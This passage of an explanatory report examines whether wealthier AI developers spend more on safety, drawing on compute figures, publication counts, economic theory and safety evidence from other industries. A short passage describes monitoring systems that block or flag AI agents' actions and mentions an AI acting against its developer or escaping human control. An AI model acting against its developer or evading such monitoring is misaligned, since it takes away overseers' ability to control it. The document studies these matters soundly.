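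OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quartz asked for comment. In a letter to US senators later in 2024, it wrote that its commitment of at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured applied to safety work across the company, not to a particular team. If so, turning down the Superalignment team did not break the promise, because OpenAI could give the compute to other safety researchers. But this reading makes the promise easier to keep, since OpenAI decides which teams' work qualifies. The four years end in July 2027. To check whether OpenAI kept the promise, outsiders would need to know how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much it has since used for safety.

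### Staff, papers and ratings

Another way to compare developers is to count safety researchers as a share of all research staff. This avoids the problem that safety work uses fewer chips than training does. But it misses engineers who spend a day a week on safety, and it becomes less informative as AI takes over more of the research. IT之家 reports that Anthropic estimates Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. A lab could now expand its safety research considerably by running more AI agents, without hiring anyone. A headcount also leaves out grants to outside researchers. Grants are easy to count because their amounts are stated, but they are weak evidence of what a company does with its own models.

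Anyone can count the research that AI developers publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. The paper used a language model to estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety. The share of work about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and clearly fell at Anthropic.

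This is weak evidence about spending, because a short blog post counts as much as a year-long project, and a paper's title may not show what it is about. Companies also use their blogs to announce products. Anthropic had more products to announce by 2025 than in 2021, so the safety share of its posts could fall even while its safety team grew, as the author acknowledges. The author thinks the DeepMind index reflects how researchers spend their time better than the two blogs do, and adds that the DeepMind safety researchers they know seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. If that is typical, cash from Alphabet's older businesses does not automatically reach the safety team at DeepMind, which Alphabet owns.

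Ratings cover more of what companies do. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts assess the developers. For the winter 2025 edition, it sent Anthropic a survey of 34 questions, mostly multiple-choice, about its risk management practices and policies, so the experts rely partly on what companies report about themselves. Such ratings also measure practices rather than spending, and good practices may be cheap. A clear whistleblowing policy costs very little, whereas a year of unsuccessful research on controlling advanced models costs a lot and might not improve the company's rating.

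### What to count as safety

Safety spending is hard to measure largely because some work has two purposes. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it less likely to do something harmful and also easier to sell. Anthropic's 6 percent excludes such work, but a company that spent its money the same way could include all of it and report 30 percent, and neither figure would be dishonest.

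Security raises the same problem. Anthropic has a system that checks what its AI agents are about to do and can block them. In August 2026, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviews what the agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 go to human reviewers. These systems protect the public from an AI that acts against its developer's wishes, but they also protect Anthropic's own code and data, which a company would want even if it had no interest in safety.

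Content moderation could distort comparisons even more. A company with a social network has to pay people to remove fraud, threats and spam, and may well describe this work as safety. Its total could then be many times larger than that of a lab that counts only research on the dangers of advanced models. The richest developers have the most users to moderate, so a broad definition would make wealth appear to lead to safety spending.

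Delayed or limited releases could add a large amount to any of these totals, but no accounts record their cost. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. According to the prospectus, the company has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that safety measures could keep up. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $5.7 billion a month. If holding back a model for a month cost it 5 percent of that, the loss would be about $280 million, slightly more than the lower estimate of its spending on safety compute for half a year. But a company has an incentive to call any delay a safety measure. Anthropic also says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded its capacity, so it could have had commercial reasons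 to limit access to a new model.

Better records would remove some of the uncertainty. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its compute by type of work and publish the totals, mainly to separate research that makes models more capable from everything else. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but think further checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error would be at least as large as all of Anthropic's reported safety research.

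### Do richer developers spend more?

Anthropic has very probably spent more on safety as it has grown richer. Its compute expense quadrupled in the year to the second quarter of 2026, so its spending on safety compute rose unless safety's share of that expense fell by at least three quarters. This does not show that financial slack caused the increase, because almost everything at Anthropic grew that year.

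There is no sound way to rank the six developers by how much they spend on safety. Half a percent of Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 would cover the higher estimate of Anthropic's safety compute, about $270 million a quarter. Alphabet may well spend more on safety than Anthropic in dollars and much less as a share of its total spending, but neither company publishes the figures needed to confirm this.

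Publication counts are the only evidence on safety shares that covers several developers over several years, and they don't favour the view that money raises the safety share. Safety's share of Anthropic's publications fell during years when investors gave the company increasing amounts of money, while the share rose at OpenAI, which depends on new funding. But what companies choose to put on their blogs is a poor guide to their budgets, and three companies are too few to separate the effect of money from their other differences. A second measurement of Anthropic's compute using the same definition, or a first one from Alphabet or OpenAI, would be better evidence.

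## Why might more money lead to more safety spending, or fail to?

The published figures are too limited to show whether richer AI developers spend more on safety. Economists and organisation theorists have long argued about what companies in general do with spare money. In some theories, it protects activities such as safety work. In others, managers spend it on growth, or the amount of safety work stays the same because the company already does as much as it thinks worthwhile.

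### Slack as a buffer

The case for a buffer goes back to *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), in which Richard Cyert and James March treated a company as a coalition of groups with different aims. Salespeople want new products, researchers want time for experiments and shareholders want profit. Cyert and March used the term organisational slack for the reserves, often hidden, that give these groups some freedom from management's constraints, as Friedberg recounts in *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*.

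In their theory, slack absorbs shocks, because a company that builds up a surplus in good years can use it in bad ones instead of cutting budgets. Slack also reduces conflict, because groups with different priorities don't have to settle their disagreement while there is enough for everyone. An AI developer with idle chips can lend some to its safety team without taking any from the team training the next model. If every chip is in use, the two teams have to argue over them, and one will get fewer than it wants.

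A company in trouble is likely to cut spending on its safety team. Cyert and March expected such a company to look for savings in departments with little power, especially those whose contribution to its main goals is hard to calculate, and they gave research as an example. Safety research fits this description well, since its main benefit is preventing accidents, which is hard to measure.

This theory gives a reason to expect slack to protect an existing safety budget, but much less reason to expect that budget to be large. For example, a company could have plenty of slack in every department and still have only three people on its safety team.

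### A reputation worth keeping

Spare cash may also protect safety by making a company more likely to survive, so that it has future business to lose. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied how the fear of losing future business can make a producer keep its promises about quality without the threat of a lawsuit. That fear is weaker at a company that may not survive.

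*Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality* (Maksimovic and Titman, 1991) showed that debt can make it harder for a firm to convince customers that it will keep its quality high. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2011), which tested the theory on airlines, explains why. Customers often cannot judge quality until after they have paid, so a firm that cuts quality saves money at once and loses customers only later. Phillips and Sertsios call this saving an "involuntary loan from consumers". If the firm goes bankrupt in the meantime, its lenders bear the loss of those customers, and if it survives, it can rebuild its reputation.

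Larkspur, the invented AI developer, can gain $5 million by skipping a month of tests on its new model. Suppose customers find out a year later that the model is unreliable, and Larkspur loses $8 million in profit. If Larkspur is sure to survive, skipping the tests costs it $3 million overall. If it has a 50 percent chance of failing before then, its owners expect to lose only $4 million later, so skipping the tests gains them $1 million on average. The risk of failure gives the owners less reason to pay for the tests, even though the tests are just as useful.

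Maksimovic and Titman found an exception, in which debt may strengthen a firm's promise of quality if its assets would sell for a high price on closure. This is probably because the owners of a debt-free firm could exploit its reputation, close it and keep the money from the sale, whereas lenders would take much of that money if the firm were in debt. The exception applies better to a hyperscaler that owns its data centres than to a lab that rents nearly all its machines.

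The theory applies to faults that customers eventually notice. A business will soon find out if its AI assistant gives wrong answers, but unless something terrible happens, it will probably never learn whether the developer skipped a test of the model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A developer with a secure future therefore has a good reason to keep its model reliable, but a weaker reason to look for rare dangers.

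### What managers do with spare money

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, thought that managers should return free cash flow to shareholders but would often rather keep it and make the company bigger. He defined free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs, which differs from the accounting measure of the same name. Growth gives managers more resources to control, their pay tends to rise with sales, and an expanding company has new posts to promote people into. Managers who can fund growth from the company's own cash also avoid having to explain it to new investors.

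Jensen's main example was the oil industry. The price of crude oil rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, which brought oil companies a lot of cash. Consumption then fell, and the industry needed to shrink. But managers kept spending heavily on exploration, although Jensen cites estimates that each dollar spent produced at most about 90 cents of value, and in some cases less than 60. They also bought companies in retailing, office equipment and mining, which were among the least successful purchases of the decade.

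If the managers of AI developers behave in the same way, they will spend spare money on data centres and larger training runs, whether or not these are worth the cost. The safety team will benefit only if the managers favour safety. Some do, or say they do, so Jensen's theory could also predict that a lab whose founders care about safety will spend more on it than shareholders would like.

Jensen recommended debt because a company that must pay interest has less cash for its managers to waste. But debt would also use up the reserves that, in Cyert and March's theory, keep budgets steady in a bad year. Shareholders may see a large safety team with no effect on sales as waste, while the public may see it as protection. Both could be right, because much of the benefit goes to people who own no shares.

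He thought debt mattered less for fast-growing companies with very profitable projects and no spare cash, because they must regularly ask investors for money, and investors examine their plans each time. OpenAI also has to do this, though it is not yet clear how profitable its projects are. Investors mostly want to know whether a company will make money, so their scrutiny could stop a wasteful data centre but could equally stop a safety project that earns nothing.

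Research on innovation suggests that slack, meaning resources beyond what an organization needs to operate, can both help and hinder innovation. Nohria and Gulati (1997), in *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?*, describe a long dispute between people who think slack lets staff try out promising ideas and people who think it leads to wasteful research. In *Is slack good or bad for innovation?* (1996), they used data on 264 departments of two multinational companies and argued that innovation rises with slack up to a point and then falls. With more slack, people experiment more, but managers become less strict about stopping bad projects. Terry Mousa and Chowdhury (2014), in *The relationship between organizational slack and innovation*, found a similar pattern between financial slack and research spending at US listed companies from 1993 to 2011, including during economic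 downturns.

Safety research is also experimental, with uncertain results, so it may follow the same pattern. If so, some slack would help a safety team that has none, but a company with a huge surplus might gain little from more. Neither study measured safety work, and nobody knows how much slack would be too much for an AI developer.

### A model of the choice

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows when extra money would reach safety. It is only an illustration. A company has W billion dollars. It spends s on safety and k on capability, which here means building and selling better models, and it can leave the rest unspent. It chooses s and k to make this total as large as possible:

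b ln s + c ln k + (W − s − k)

The numbers b and c measure how much the company values safety and capability. The natural logarithm, ln, gives each kind of spending diminishing returns, so the first billion adds more value than the tenth. The last term is the unspent money, which adds one for each billion.

At any level of spending, the next dollar adds b/s if it goes to safety and c/k if it goes to capability. A company with plenty of money keeps spending until a dollar adds no more than it would be worth in the bank. This happens when b/s and c/k both equal 1, so s = b and k = c. The company needs b + c billion dollars to get that far. If it has less, it spends everything and divides the money so that b/s equals c/k, which gives

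s = Wb/(b + c)

Let b be 5 and c be 95, so a company can use up to $100 billion. The table compares a company that has $50 billion with one that has $200 billion, before and after a rival releases a much better model and the fear of falling behind doubles c to 190.

| Money ($ billion) | Value of capability, c | Safety | Capability | Unspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 0 |
| 200 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
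| 50 | 190 | 1.3 | 48.7 | 0 |
| 200 | 190 | 5 | 190 | 5 |

Before the race, the richer company has four times as much money but spends only twice as much on safety. Another $200 billion would not increase its safety spending, because it has already done all the safety work it considers worth paying for.

The race cuts the poorer company's safety spending almost in half. The richer company pays for the extra capability work from money it was not using, so its safety budget stays at $5 billion. This unused money is the buffer, and it also protects safety spending if a company's funds shrink. If both companies lost 40 percent of their money before the race began, the poorer one would cut safety from $2.5 billion to $1.5 billion and the richer one would cut nothing.

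But the buffer protects the amount spent on safety, not safety's share of total spending. At the richer company, that share falls from 5 percent to 2.6 percent during the race. The buffer can also run out. The company has only $5 billion left unspent, and if c rose again to 285, it would have to cut safety spending to about $3.4 billion.

Jensen's managers would behave differently because they see little value in unspent money. If they saw none, they would spend the whole $200 billion, including $10 billion on safety. That is twice as much as before, but the race would cut it to $5.1 billion, because a company that always spends everything has no buffer, however much money it has.

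W should exclude money the company has already promised to others. Even after subtracting what it owes for compute, Anthropic looks like the richer company in the table over one year, but this is much less certain over ten years. OpenAI is closer to the poorer company in the table.

### When money cannot buy compute

So far the model assumes that a company can buy whatever it can afford. Suppose instead that each unit of safety or capability work needs one unit of compute, which costs $1 billion, and that only 50 units are for sale. The company with $200 billion can spend only $50 billion, so it divides the compute exactly as the poorer company divides its money. Its safety work falls by about half, from 2.5 units before the race to 1.3 afterwards, even though it has $150 billion left.

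Anthropic in 2026 fits this case better than the one with money to spare, at least for work that needs a lot of compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the company's servers were not keeping up with demand and that paying customers were hitting usage limits and outages. Parekh, in *AI*, a technology newsletter, quotes a press report in which Amodei said growth had overwhelmed the company and increased its need for computing power.

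The research group Epoch AI examined how Anthropic's suppliers pay for its new computing capacity and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Lenders had provided about $35 billion for systems built on Google's TPU chips and another $15.2 billion for data centres. They did so largely because Anthropic had promised years of payments, and Broadcom and Google had agreed to support some of the payments if others failed to make them.

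A rich company can usually get more compute by outbidding others. In the model with 50 units, one more unit normally costs $1 billion, but the company would pay up to $2 billion for it before the race and up to $3.9 billion afterwards. Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals in the third quarter were a purchase of this kind. Slack still helps such a company, and it still protects salaries and outside testing, but each dollar spent on compute buys less safety work.

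### What makes safety worth paying for

In the model, a company with money and compute to spare spends b on safety. Doubling b from 5 to 10 doubles the richer company's safety budget and raises the poorer company's from $2.5 billion to about $4.8 billion. Anything that makes a company value safety more therefore raises its safety spending whether it is rich or poor, and at a rich company it may be the only thing that does.

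Customers are one possible source of that value. Anthropic told investors that its safety positioning may attract businesses and other organisations as customers. If so, safety work partly pays for itself, and a company short of cash would have a reason to keep it. The statement alone is weak evidence of what customers will pay for, because Anthropic had an incentive to present its safety costs to investors as good for business.

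*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how far customers can push a developer towards safety. One provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give travellers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the basic version, the firms bear the whole cost of such accidents.

The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with it over the price of access, decides how much further safety training to do with its own data, and chooses how much to sell. The provider has a reason to invest because it can charge the agencies more for a safer model, which saves them money. But the agencies keep part of the saving, so the provider may invest less than would be best for the industry.

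An invented case of Tsoy's model shows the size of the gap. There are 100 agencies, and each wants safety training worth 60 units of its own data. The provider's data is less relevant to any one agency, so n units of it replace only √n units of the agency's own. All data costs the same. The provider's n units therefore save the agencies 100√n units in total. After subtracting the cost, the industry's gain is

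100√n − n

which is largest when n is 2,500. If the provider can charge for only half of the saving, its own gain is

50√n − n

which is largest when n is 625. The provider does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry.

The chatbots are just as safe in this case, because each agency makes up the difference by collecting 35 units of data instead of 10. The industry pays for 4,125 units when 3,500 would have been enough. If the agencies do no safety training, they cannot make up for what the provider leaves out, and the chatbots can be less safe.

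Competition gives the agencies a reason to invest more in safety, because an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Tsoy finds that they therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. But fiercer competition can also reduce their profits so much that total investment in safety falls.

In Tsoy's model, the provider can afford every investment that would pay off, but it may still invest too little because it cannot collect enough of the benefit. Larger cash reserves would not change its decision. The decision would change if the provider had more customers, had a stronger bargaining position, or charged for a subscription instead of for each use. Making the provider legally responsible for some of the agencies' existing accident costs would have no effect on the decision, because the provider would raise its price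 to match.

Tsoy studies errors that have a limited impact and become predictably less likely as the developer adds training data, not catastrophes. He also assumes that accidents cost little compared with the size of the business. Nobody has a similar curve for how training affects the chance that an AI system escapes human control, and the cost of such an event could exceed the value of every company involved. Even for ordinary errors, his main measure of welfare omits direct harm to consumers, which he adds in an appendix. His results therefore support the idea that customers will pay for reliable products, but not that they will pay enough to prevent disasters.

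The people who run a company can also value safety for its own sake. Anthropic's directors can legally do so because the company has a duty to balance profit against other interests. A trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, and its members are meant to have no financial stake in the company. How much this raises b depends on whom the trust chooses. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety.

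The same leaders also decide how much they value capability. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this has a very high c, and could find uses for almost any amount of money before it had some left over as a buffer.

### Harm to outsiders and research that rivals can copy

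A company has less reason to prevent harm when other people would suffer most of it. Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Nearly all the people at risk are neither its shareholders nor its customers. Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, but only up to what it owns.

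*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses this limit on what a developer can lose, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues that insurance could correct some of these weak incentives. For example, suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm and has a 1 percent chance of happening, so the expected harm is $1 billion. A developer with $250 billion of assets could pay the full amount, so its expected loss is also $1 billion. A developer with $20 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $0.2 billion. If a safety measure costs $0.5 billion and removes the risk, only the richer developer saves money by paying for it.

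Wealth can raise b because a richer company has more to lose in a lawsuit. This effect depends on courts finding the company responsible, and it stops once the harm exceeds what even the richest company owns. It gives no protection against human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

Rivals can also copy safety research, a problem that wealth does little to solve. Suppose a new method for detecting deception in AI models costs $100 million to develop and would be worth $50 million to each of six developers. It would be worth $300 million to them together, but any one of them would lose $50 million by paying for it alone, whether it had $1 billion in the bank or $200 billion. Trout argues that such spillovers, together with the large cost of starting the research, lead developers to do too little of it.

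One AI developer's good reputation can also benefit the others. Trout compares a serious AI accident to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which damaged the whole nuclear industry's reputation. Every AI developer would gain if the others took more care, but each bears only part of the harm that its own carelessness could do to the industry, while competition for customers rewards the developer that moves fastest.

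These problems affect some safety work more than others. A developer keeps most of the benefit of making its own model more reliable, because customers pay for that model. It keeps much less of the benefit of publishing a method that every lab can use, or of testing for a danger that would mainly hurt strangers. A rich company could therefore have a large and growing safety budget and still spend little on preventing catastrophes. If the six developers split the cost of the new detection method equally, each would pay about $17 million for something worth $50 million to it, so even the poorest would have a reason to join.

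## What happened to safety in other industries?

The economic theories are hard to test on AI developers, because there are few developers and they publish little about their safety spending. Other industries have better data on safety, because employers log injuries, governments investigate plane crashes, and manufacturers recall faulty products. Since the 1980s, economists have compared these data with companies' accounts. Most studies find that safety gets worse when companies are short of money, but the effects are usually modest and some studies find none.

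### Debt, cash and injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, compared injuries at 25,380 US workplaces with the finances of the 2,251 companies that owned them. The injury figures came from a government survey for 2002 to 2009, which employers had to answer from their injury logs. Workplaces averaged 4.13 injuries a year for every 100 workers, and slightly less than a third of these injuries kept someone off work for at least a day. Cohn and Wardlaw counted injuries because companies do not generally track what they spend on safety. AI developers do not generally track it either.

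Cohn and Wardlaw looked at changes over time at the same workplace, and allowed for changes that affected a whole industry or state. Comparing different companies could mislead, because a factory full of heavy machines is more dangerous than an office, and its owner may also borrow more, since machines make good security for a loan. When a company's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6 percent higher the next year. At a site with 1,000 workers, that is a rise from about 41 injuries a year to about 44. Injuries that kept people off work rose by 6.5 percent. These increases are modest, but larger than existing estimates of how much an inspection that ends in a penalty reduces injuries.

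Debt in the previous two years predicted injuries, while debt in later years did not. This makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

The results for cash reserves were less clear. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. Perhaps well-managed companies save more and also look after their workers better. The lack of a link within workplaces is weak evidence against the idea that reserves by themselves protect safety, because most workplaces appeared in the survey only once and the others about three times each.

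Cohn and Wardlaw used three events that each changed the cash of some companies for reasons unrelated to safety. They matched the workplaces of those companies with similar ones that the event did not affect, and compared injuries at both. This comes close to an ideal experiment, in which one of two identical companies would be given money at random.

| Event | Affected workplaces | Estimated effect on injuries of a large change in cash flow |
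|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those of companies with foreign profits | 8.7 percent fewer when cash flow rises |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Those of companies with a lot of debt due within a year | 11.9 percent more when cash flow falls |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers | 8.4 percent fewer when cash flow rises |

The tax holiday let American companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent, and they brought home $312 billion. In the credit crisis, lenders stopped renewing loans, so a company whose debts happened to fall due in 2008 had to find the cash elsewhere. The oil price rose from about $25 a barrel to more than $130 and then fell to the $40s. These swings greatly changed how much money an oil company had, but had little effect on the dangers inside its other factories.

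The percentages in the table are for a change in yearly cash flow equal to 14.6 percent of a company's assets, far more than these events brought. The tax holiday was worth about 4 percent of assets to the owner of the average affected workplace, and injuries fell by about 2.4 percent. Both the tax holiday and the oil price had stronger effects at companies with more debt. That fits a financing constraint, because a company that can borrow easily has less need of a windfall.

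Each experiment has weaknesses. In the credit crisis, the two groups of workplaces already differed in several ways, including how their injury rates were changing. The 11.9 percent figure may also be too high, since the coefficient beside it in the paper implies about 9 percent. The oil experiment had only 150 affected workplaces, owned by 19 companies. The tax holiday offers the cleanest comparison, but when Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces within the same industry, its effect was statistically significant in only one of their two types of model. Still, any other explanation would have to account for the same pattern in three events that affected different companies, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its exact size.

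Cohn and Wardlaw also found that investors put a lower value on companies with more injuries. A large rise in a company's injury rate was associated with a 6.1 percent fall in its value the next year, or very roughly $99,000 for each injury. Bad management could explain part of this link, because it can hurt workers and put off investors. But if the estimate is even roughly right, companies short of cash were cutting safety measures that would have paid for themselves. Myers and Majluf's model predicts this kind of lost opportunity at a firm without financial slack.

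An earlier study, Golbe and Filer's *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, found the reverse for debt. It used 5,492 government safety inspections at 793 plants between 1972 and 1987. Inspectors found fewer violations at companies with higher profit margins and, in general, at companies with more debt. One possible reason, from Jensen, is that debt forces managers to run a company more efficiently. Another is that lenders like equipment they can check on and seize, so an indebted company may buy the guards and machines that the rules require and spend less on other safety methods. It would then have fewer violations even if its workers were no safer. Cohn and Wardlaw likewise suggest that a company can cut safety in ways that lead to injuries without breaking a rule. An AI developer could do the same by running every test in its safety framework while cutting the research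 that might reveal dangers nobody had listed.

### Profits and plane crashes

Economists became interested in airline safety after the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, when critics feared that price competition would lead airlines to skimp on maintenance. An early study by Devra Golbe (1986) gave little support to this fear. According to *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991), Golbe looked at 11 large domestic airlines in 1963–66 and 1967–70 and found that the more profitable ones had slightly more accidents, but the difference could easily have been chance.

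Golbe had little chance of detecting a modest effect with such a small sample. Each period covered 11 airlines over four years, or 44 airline-years. At the average rate in Rose's larger sample, about 1.35 accidents per airline per year, there would be about 59 accidents in each period. Chance alone would typically move that total up or down by about 8, or 13 percent, so an effect of 5 or 10 percent would be hard to distinguish from chance.

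*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the operating margins of 35 airlines with their accidents in the following year, using data from 1957 to 1986. Operating margin is operating profit as a share of revenue. Rose controlled for flight length, the airline's experience and the general improvement in aviation. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At 1980s accident rates, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. The effect was larger when Rose compared each airline with its own average, so the result is unlikely to come only from some airlines having managers who were good at both profit and safety.

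Rose found that the link was strongest at the smaller airlines in her sample, with no clear effect at the largest. There were too few accidents to settle whether small and large airlines really differed, so she also examined incidents, which are dangerous events that stop short of an accident. Each extra percentage point of profit margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but at the largest airlines reported incidents rose with profit. This could partly reflect reporting, since airlines have some discretion over what they call an incident.

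Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that regulators may watch them more closely and leave them less room to cut. Either would also help explain why Golbe, who studied only the largest airlines, found so little. A later study by Georges Dionne and colleagues, summarised by Cohn and Wardlaw, found that debt had some effect on airline accidents, but only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. An airline's finances seem to affect its safety most when it is in serious financial trouble.

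Madsen (2013), in *Perils and profits*, found a different pattern. He studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents, and compared each airline's profits with a target based on its recent performance. BYU, Madsen's university, reports that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its target. An accident became 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent that the airline's performance was above or below the target. The pattern held when he repeated the analysis with 5,829 incidents.

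Madsen thinks people take more risks when a goal is just within reach, often without realising it. An airline far below its target cannot reach it by postponing some maintenance, and an airline far above it doesn't need to. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, describes a similar pattern in workplace injuries at companies that barely met analysts' profit forecasts.

A peak in accidents near airlines' profit targets could make studies that look for a straight line disagree. If most airlines in a sample are above their targets, accidents will fall as profits rise, as Rose found. If most are below, accidents will rise with profits, and an even mixture may show nothing. Nobody has shown that this explains the difference between Golbe and Rose, and sample size and the choice of airlines may be enough to explain it. Still, Madsen's result makes it risky to assume that every extra dollar of profit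 makes an airline a little safer. He also told The Daily Universe (*BYU study finds link between airline profitability and risk*, 2012) that the effects were "still very small" because flying was already so safe.

Golbe and Filer cite a 1990 study by Wayne Talley and Philip Bossert, which found that an airline's profits were related to its spending on maintenance, but that this spending had no significant relation to accidents. Perhaps the extra maintenance prevented delays rather than crashes, or there were too few accidents to detect a benefit.

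Less profitable airlines sometimes respond more strongly to a crash. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* describes a study of how airlines responded to accidents that destroyed an aircraft. Among airlines with good safety records, those with low profits increased their sales of aircraft by 55 percent, compared with 29 percent at those with high profits. The researchers think that a less profitable airline has more to fear from a second accident or a scandal. Senior managers also decide whether to replace aircraft, and they know what a crash could do to the company, while people below them make the small savings on maintenance or training. A shortage of money could therefore weaken everyday safety but still lead to an expensive response to a highly visible disaster.

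### Recalls, hospitals and nuclear plants

Companies lose money directly when their workers are injured or their planes crash, but most of the harm from faulty products falls on customers. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. To separate the effect of money from the effect of bad management, they used two events that reduced the cash flow of whole industries. They also compared companies by how much of their debt was due when the financial crisis began, much as Cohn and Wardlaw did, and found that those with more debt due went on to have more recalls.

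A hospital can lose credit because of events outside it that have nothing to do with its patients. US regulators run stress tests to check whether large banks could survive a severe recession, and a tested bank may respond by lending less, including to hospitals. *Merchants of Death* (Aghamolla, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2024) compared hospitals before and after this happened. The affected hospitals used their resources more intensively, but their care got worse on a variety of measures. More patients returned to hospital after treatment and more died, even after the researchers adjusted for how ill they had been.

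The hospital study is especially relevant to organisations that depend on outside funding. A bank's stress test does not reduce demand for a hospital's services, yet the loss of credit still affected the hospital's patients. An AI lab with growing sales could face similar pressure if its investors or lenders withdrew for reasons unrelated to the lab.

Research on whether a company's finances affect its safety is mixed in other industries. Golbe and Filer report that an earlier study of railways in the 1960s found weaker safety records at companies in financial difficulty, and that a 1992 study of trucking also found a link between finances and safety. But Jonathan Feinstein's 1989 study of nuclear power plants, which used bond ratings to judge the owners' financial strength, found no evidence that economic incentives affected safety. Nuclear plants are supervised much more closely than trucks,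 so their managers may have had less freedom to cut spending on safety.

Nuclear power is in some ways the closest of these industries to AI, because the worst accidents are very rare and mainly threaten outsiders. Feinstein's result is therefore a reason not to assume that a shortage of money always makes dangerous technology more dangerous, though it may reflect strict regulation more than the technology itself. The published studies may also exaggerate how consistent the link between finances and safety is, since journals tend to prefer papers that find an effect.

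### A rich company that cut costs

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. BP was not short of money, having made a profit of more than $15 billion in 2004. Cohn and Wardlaw recount that the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, partly blamed the explosion on a decision to leave a worn valve in place because of pressure to cut costs.

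The Board's final report, in 2007, traced that pressure to BP's senior executives. In 1999, soon after merging with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, BP set a target of cutting the refinery's budget by 25 percent. It set a target of another 25 percent cut for 2005, although much of the equipment was in disrepair. The company could have paid for repairs many times over, but the refinery's managers had to meet a lower budget.

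The same could happen to an AI safety team inside a large technology group. The group's reserves protect the team only if someone with authority over the money decides to spend it on safety. Managers may have little reason to ask for it, especially when their bosses judge them by this year's costs and an accident may be ten years away. *For whom does safety pay?* (2015) draws on several disasters, including the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. It argues that what matters is whether safety benefits the people who make the decisions, and concludes that all too often it does not.

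The Board also found that managers at Texas City had taken the refinery's low rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was safe. Falls and cuts happened often enough to measure, but their frequency revealed little about the risk of an explosion. We can therefore learn only so much about catastrophes from the injury studies, because a company can reduce everyday accidents while the risk of a much larger one grows.

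Texas City shows that a company can fail to fix equipment it knows is worn out even when it has enough money to do so. It cannot show how often rich companies neglect safety, because it is one case and investigators look for cost-cutting more carefully after a disaster than at refineries that never explode.

### Does safety pay for itself?

If safe companies do better in the long run, a sensible owner will pay for safety even without slack, at least when someone will lend the money. Cohn and Wardlaw's figures on company value support the idea that safe companies do better, but *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell and colleagues, 2020) found evidence against it. The study followed more than 100,000 organisations in the US state of Oregon for 25 years. Those with safe workplaces were generally less likely to survive, and survived for less time.

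The study measured safety by each organisation's history of disabling injury claims, according to Safety+Health's *Researchers study link between worker safety, business longevity*. The organisations with the best prospects gained most from not providing a safe workplace. *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* (2020), a university press release, identifies these as older, larger organisations. If so, the companies best able to afford safety may have the least financial reason to provide it.

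The data do not show why organisations with claims survived longer. They may have saved money on safety, or worked their staff harder. But an organisation that lasts longer also has more time to record a claim, and one with more workers has more people who might be hurt. The result therefore depends on how well the researchers adjusted for age and size.

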